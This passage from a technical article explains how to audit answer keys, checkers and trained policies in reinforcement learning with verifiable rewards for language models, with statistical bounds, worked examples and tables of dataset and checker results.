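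Two more datasets combine existing collections. *Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) draws on competition, school and machine-generated questions. The mathematics set in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) comes mainly from the NuminaMath-1.5 collection.

| Dataset | Questions | Origin of the answers | What models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | About 40,000 | Official competition solutions and two existing datasets | Extracted the answers to the AMC and AIME questions |
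| DAPO-Math-17K | 17,000 | Websites and competition pages | Rewrote questions and calculated the new answers |
| Skywork-OR1, mathematics | About 105,000 before the difficulty filter | Existing datasets, including DeepScaleR | Attempted each question and judged its wording |
| Big-Math | 251,122 | Existing datasets, with a third of the items machine-generated | Rewrote 47,010 multiple-choice questions and attempted most of the others |
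| DeepMath-103K | About 103,000 | DeepSeek-R1, plus 8,000 items from another dataset | Rewrote questions and supplied the answers |
| WebInstruct-verified | About 230,000 | People writing on websites | Selected, extracted and filtered the answers |

Because these datasets overlap, one wrong answer can spread to several of them. The same question can also have different labellers in different datasets. For example, *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the solutions in NuminaMath as unreliable, so it uses a Qwen model to solve the questions again and a reward model to select answers. The record should cover each item, because a single description of the whole dataset would hide such differences.

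### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Several of these developers removed questions on which a model's answers never matched the key. For most of Big-Math, a question stayed only if one of two Llama models matched the key at least once. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash attempt each question eight times, then dropped questions on which none or all of the attempts matched.

Suppose a key has 1,000 entries, of which 60 are wrong because of typing slips and 40 because of a common misconception. The filter model never produces the slips, but it gives the misconceived answer 30% of the time. Over eight attempts, it has a 94% chance of matching each misconceived entry at least once. The filter therefore removes all 60 slips and keeps about 38 of the 40 misconceptions. If it also keeps every correct entry, the error rate falls from 10% to about 4%.

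The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the 60 slips would rarely have matched a rollout and the policy would have learned almost nothing from them. If the policy shares the filter model's misconception, the remaining errors are the kind that Yang and colleagues called active. Albalak and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can keep a wrong answer that matches "a commonly made mistake".

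Filters based on agreement can also let broken questions through. Skywork-OR1's developers removed questions that the policy got right in none or all of 16 attempts. Human evaluators then read a few hundred of the remaining questions and found some that nobody could answer properly, such as "Which number is greater than 0.7". The policy had still matched the key on these at least once, perhaps by guessing or because it had seen similar questions in training. The developers then had two language models vote 16 times each on whether a question was clear and complete. A question needed only nine favourable votes out of 32, so it could pass even if one model rejected it every time.

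Requiring several solutions to agree is stricter, but it can still let wrong answers through. If DeepSeek-R1 gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, three solutions would agree on the wrong answer 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and on the right one 2.7% of the time (0.3³). Among questions like this that pass the filter, 89% would have wrong answers. Comparing the solutions with a human answer, where one exists, protects against this. The whole pipeline for building DeepMath-103K, including this procedure, took $138,000 in GPT-4o fees and 127,000 hours of GPU time.

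Auditing a key with a different model helps only if that model makes different mistakes from the one that wrote the key. When Goel and colleagues had language models judge answers without a key, every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate. A Qwen auditor may therefore be too lenient with a key that another Qwen model wrote.

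### Solving a random sample again

The most direct way to audit an answer key is to draw a random sample of questions and have a competent person answer them without seeing the stored answers, since a plausible but wrong answer could influence their judgment. If the person's answer differs from the key's, a third party decides which is right.

The two researchers who reviewed each of Zhu and Kang's 600 database questions disagreed only twice. That is reassuring, but the second researcher started from a proposed answer, which makes agreement more likely than if they had solved the question without seeing one.

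A sample with no errors gives an upper limit on the key's error rate. If the true rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n random items is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the limit at 95% confidence:

$$e_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a check of 100 items finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 2.95%. Zhu and Kang used this limit for the GPT-5 judge that rechecked their wrong answer key. Finding one error in 100 raises the limit to about 4.7%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 items without an error. A key with 40,000 entries could pass the 100-item check and still contain nearly 1,200 mistakes.

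Small samples can be very misleading. Zhu and Kang initially found that eight of 20 supposedly wrong answers were right, and a standard 95% interval for that proportion runs from about 22% to 61%.

The bound also depends on which items the auditor checks and which errors the auditor notices. If Zhu and Kang had tested their revised judge on the same 100 items again, they would have learned only that it now handled the mistakes they had already seen. If an auditor notices only half of the errors, a clean sample of 100 is consistent with a true error rate as high as about 6%. If the auditor shares one of the labeller's misconceptions, the sample gives no information about the errors that misconception causes.

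A low overall error rate can also hide a high rate in one group. If 5% of the invoices come from one supplier, a random sample of 100 will contain about five from that supplier. Finding no errors in those five is consistent with an error rate of up to 45%. An auditor who suspects one supplier, labeller or type of question needs a separate sample from that group.

An audit mainly takes skilled time, perhaps a few minutes for an invoice and hours for a hard mathematics question. A strong model can recheck a whole key if people audit a sample of its verdicts, as was done with GPT-5. A developer with a small budget can also buy answers where they would change the update most, as CARE did. That may find more harmful errors, but it can't provide the 3% bound, which requires a random sample.

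### Looking for labels that don't fit

Confident learning is a method for finding likely mistakes without solving the items again. It suits keys with a fixed set of labels, such as "paid" and "unpaid", and has three main steps:

1. Train a classifier on most of the items and have it predict the labels of the rest. Repeat with different splits until every item has a prediction from a classifier that didn't train on it.
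2. For each label, take the items that carry it in the key and average the probability that the classifier gives to that label. This average is the label's threshold.
3. Flag an item if the classifier gives a different label a probability at or above that label's threshold.

If the threshold is 0.9 for "paid" and 0.7 for "unpaid", the method flags an invoice labelled "unpaid" when the classifier gives "paid" a probability of 0.93, but not 0.80. The separate thresholds allow for a classifier that is generally more confident about one label than another. Counting the flagged items also gives an estimate of how often the key confuses each pair of labels.

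This works best for mistakes that break the key's usual pattern. If a script marks every invoice from one supplier as paid, the classifier can learn that pattern, and its predictions will agree with the wrong labels. It might even flag an entry that someone had corrected by hand. Splitting the data doesn't help, because the same script labelled both parts.

This takes little computing for a small classifier, but someone still has to inspect the flagged items. For keys with open-ended answers, a rough substitute is flagging questions on which a model consistently gives an answer other than the stored one. That test also misses mistakes that the model and the labeller share.

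### Comparing two labellers

A developer can also have two people or models label the same items independently. If each question has one right answer and the labellers disagree on 12% of questions, at least one is wrong on each of those questions, so their error rates add up to at least 12%. The disagreement rate doesn't set an upper limit, because both labellers may give the same wrong answer. The three-labeller formula can estimate each labeller's accuracy, but only if their errors are independent.

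Raw agreement is also hard to interpret when one label is much more common than the others. In *From Proof to Program* (2025), two researchers judged 40 mathematics problems on whether Python would be helpful and whether it would be enough to solve the problem. They agreed on 37 of the 40, or 92.5%, for both questions. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance, was 0.724 for the first question and 0.531 for the second:

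$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Solving for p_e gives about 73% on the first question and 84% on the second, so the same three disagreements count more heavily against the second set of labels.

The two researchers also checked the labels from GPT-5, which had done most of the labelling for the dataset. Both researchers agreed with GPT-5 on 76.2% of the problems it put in the category they wanted to keep. Good agreement between the researchers therefore didn't guarantee equally good agreement with the model.

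### Testing a checker with equivalent answers

A checker can mark answers incorrectly even when the key is correct. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested checkers by rewriting a stored answer in a way that can't change its meaning, such as adding a full stop or a space. A checker that rejects the rewrite is definitely wrong, so nobody has to judge the case. Changing the answer's meaning, such as by adding 1 to a number, tests for false positives in the same way.

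Xin applied 43 kinds of change to 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers:

| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Answers on which it gave a verdict | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| String rules from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | 100% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | 100% | Spaces and punctuation |
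| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | Spaces and punctuation |

Math-Verify's default setting failed mostly on spaces and punctuation, which caused 93% of its failures. It accepted ½ written in LaTeX, the usual notation for mathematics, but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so a reader who knows only that Math-Verify was used can tell little about which answers were accepted.

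The checker in the second row was right whenever it gave a verdict on an equivalent answer, and all its failures came from crashes or similar problems. Fixing it would mean handling more formats, not changing how it compares answers. Xin therefore recommends reporting coverage, the share of inputs on which a checker returns any verdict.

That checker also made a systematic false-positive error. It accepted any number within 0.01% of the stored one, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the stored number was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. The false-positive rate was 16% across all the numbers tested, but the error would never occur with a key whose answers all lie between 0 and 999, and could occur often with a key that has many large invoice totals.

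The percentages in the table call for some caution. Xin scored each checker only on formats it claims to handle, so the sets of rewrites differed, and 2,000 of the stored answers were synthetic. Without the synthetic answers, acceptance still ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%. The audit runs on ordinary processors and needs no human judges. But it doesn't measure how often a policy writes answers in these forms, and Xin didn't train any models. The audit also can't detect a wrong entry in the key, because every test treats the stored answer as correct.

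### Testing a checker on the policy's responses

To find out how often a checker fails in practice, an auditor needs real responses. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) used real responses to Big-Math problems and found the high rate of false rejections mentioned earlier. The Skywork developers compared five checkers on their policy's solutions and excluded two after a first look. One lost the exponent when it read a², and the other sometimes stalled.

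Model-written checkers need the same treatment. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate checking program for each mathematical theorem. One of the researchers judged 177 of the policies' outputs, 101 that the programs had accepted and 76 that they had rejected, and found no mistakes caused by a faulty program. If the outputs were a random sample, the earlier formula implies that such mistakes affect at most about 3% of accepted outputs and 4% of rejected ones. Only one person judged the outputs, so an error in a program could have gone unnoticed if that person made the same error.

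Several responses to the same question provide less information than the same number of responses to different questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which checker failures within groups of eight rollouts had a correlation of 0.53. At that correlation, the standard formula for grouped samples implies that 800 verdicts on 100 questions provide only as much information as about 800 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or 170, independent verdicts.

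An early audit can also become outdated. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without an answer key that rejected 68% of wrong responses from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. That study didn't use reinforcement learning, but a policy that improves during training could cause a similar drop. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring checker errors at the start and end of training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends searching for false positives before training by giving the checker many unusual inputs and comparing a strict version with a permissive one.

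For programming tasks, a small audit can find many of the test suites that reward wrong code. According to Gupta and Joshi, 16 sample programs per task were enough to predict which of Zhang's test suites would do so, and repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false positives. In another study, an automatic procedure repaired nine of 11 faulty software-engineering tasks for $3.60.

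### Testing whether the policy learned the rule

Auditing the key shows which mistakes a policy could have learned, but not whether it learned them. To test that, the auditor writes down the suspected rule precisely enough for a program to apply it, for example "take the largest number on the page". The auditor then collects new items, determines their correct answers, and keeps the items where the rule's answer differs from the correct one. Finally, the auditor measures how often the policy gives the rule's answer on those items.

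If the largest-number rule is right on 80% of invoices, 500 random invoices will contain about 100 discriminating ones. When a policy gives the rule's answer on a share q of n such items, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

With q = 0.5 and n = 100, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 10 points either way. Halving it would take 400 discriminating items, or about 2,000 random invoices.

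To identify the 100 invoices that matter, somebody has to find the correct answer for all 500. Searching for invoices that mention a credit limit would be faster, but it would find only that type of discriminating item. The auditor can also make discriminating items by editing invoices. Adding a credit limit of 2,000 to an invoice with 340 due changes the rule's answer to 2,000 and leaves the correct answer at 340. Helff and colleagues used a similar idea when they renamed the trains in their puzzles. Edited invoices may look artificial, so the test should also include some real ones.

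### Comparing the policy with two other models

A single percentage doesn't reveal what training on the flawed key did. The untrained model may already have favoured the largest number, and training can change how often a policy gives any readable answer. These invented results on 100 discriminating invoices show why the auditor needs two comparisons:

| Model | Correct answer | Rule's answer | Other or no answer |
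|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| After training on a correct key | 88 | 6 | 6 |
| After training on the rule's key | 52 | 42 | 6 |

The policy trained on the rule's key gives the rule's answer 12 more times than the untrained model does, and the correct answer 12 more times too, because fewer of its responses give neither. Among responses that give one of the two, the rule's share rises only from 43% to 45%. An auditor who made only this comparison might conclude that the policy had just learned to finish its answers.

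The model trained on a correct key gives the rule's answer only 6 times, so the choice of key accounts for a difference of 36. Comparing both models with the untrained model shows that training on correct answers removed most of an existing habit, while training on the rule's answers preserved and perhaps strengthened it. Without this comparison, the auditor might think that the flawed key had taught the policy the whole habit.

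All three models should answer the same invoices, because comparing them item by item is more precise. Suppose that training on the rule's key switches the policy to the rule's answer on 18 of 100 invoices and away from it on 6. Agreement with the rule then rises by 12 points, with a standard error of about 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 if the two models had answered separate sets of 100. Neither standard error includes the variation between training runs, so each version of the key needs several runs with the same settings.

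Producing a correct key for the whole training set would mean labelling it by hand, which the developer used a rule to avoid. It takes less work to correct a few hundred items and train one policy on the original answers and another on the corrected ones, as Zhu and Kang did with their 600 database questions. A policy trained on a format reward is another useful comparison because it shows how much of the change comes from finishing answers properly.

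Testing the policy on its training invoices as well can help show whether it learned the rule or memorised the answers. A policy that has memorised the key will give the rule's answer far more often on the discriminating invoices it was trained on than on new ones.

### When nobody knows the rule

The test can miss a rule that differs from the one the auditor wrote down. For example, a policy might have learned to report the largest number in the bottom half of the page, which would match the suspected rule on only some invoices. Sorting the policy's mistakes on correctly labelled items by type can suggest a better description of the rule it learned.

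A partial-input baseline can reveal a shortcut that nobody has identified yet. For the invoices, an auditor could train a small model on the numbers without the words around them. If it predicts the key almost perfectly, the key probably depends on the numbers and not on their meaning. If several labellers wrote the key, the auditor can also train a policy on one labeller's items and test it on another's, as Geva and colleagues did with crowd workers. Neither test can find a mistake that all the labellers share and that depends on the whole input.

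### What a study should report

Gupta and Joshi propose a list of items for studies of RLVR to report. In shortened form, they are:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Checker | Name, version, settings and coverage, with separate details for the grader used in the final tests |
| Checker errors | False-positive and false-negative rates, or J with an interval, on the policy's responses at the start and end of training; any pattern in the errors; results of attempts to fool a model judge |
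| Training | True reward alongside training reward; best and final results; pass@k as well as single-attempt accuracy; variation between runs |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; random and format rewards as controls; tests newer than the model; results by question and category |
| Rewards without a trusted key | Accuracy of the rewards against true answers, not only accuracy of the votes |
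| Data | Audited answers, with the verdicts and code made public |

They also advise against using entropy as a sign that training is healthy.

The list includes an audit of the answers, but not a record of who or what wrote each one or a test on discriminating items. Both omissions matter when a rule wrote the key, because an average such as J can hide errors like those on the discriminating invoices.
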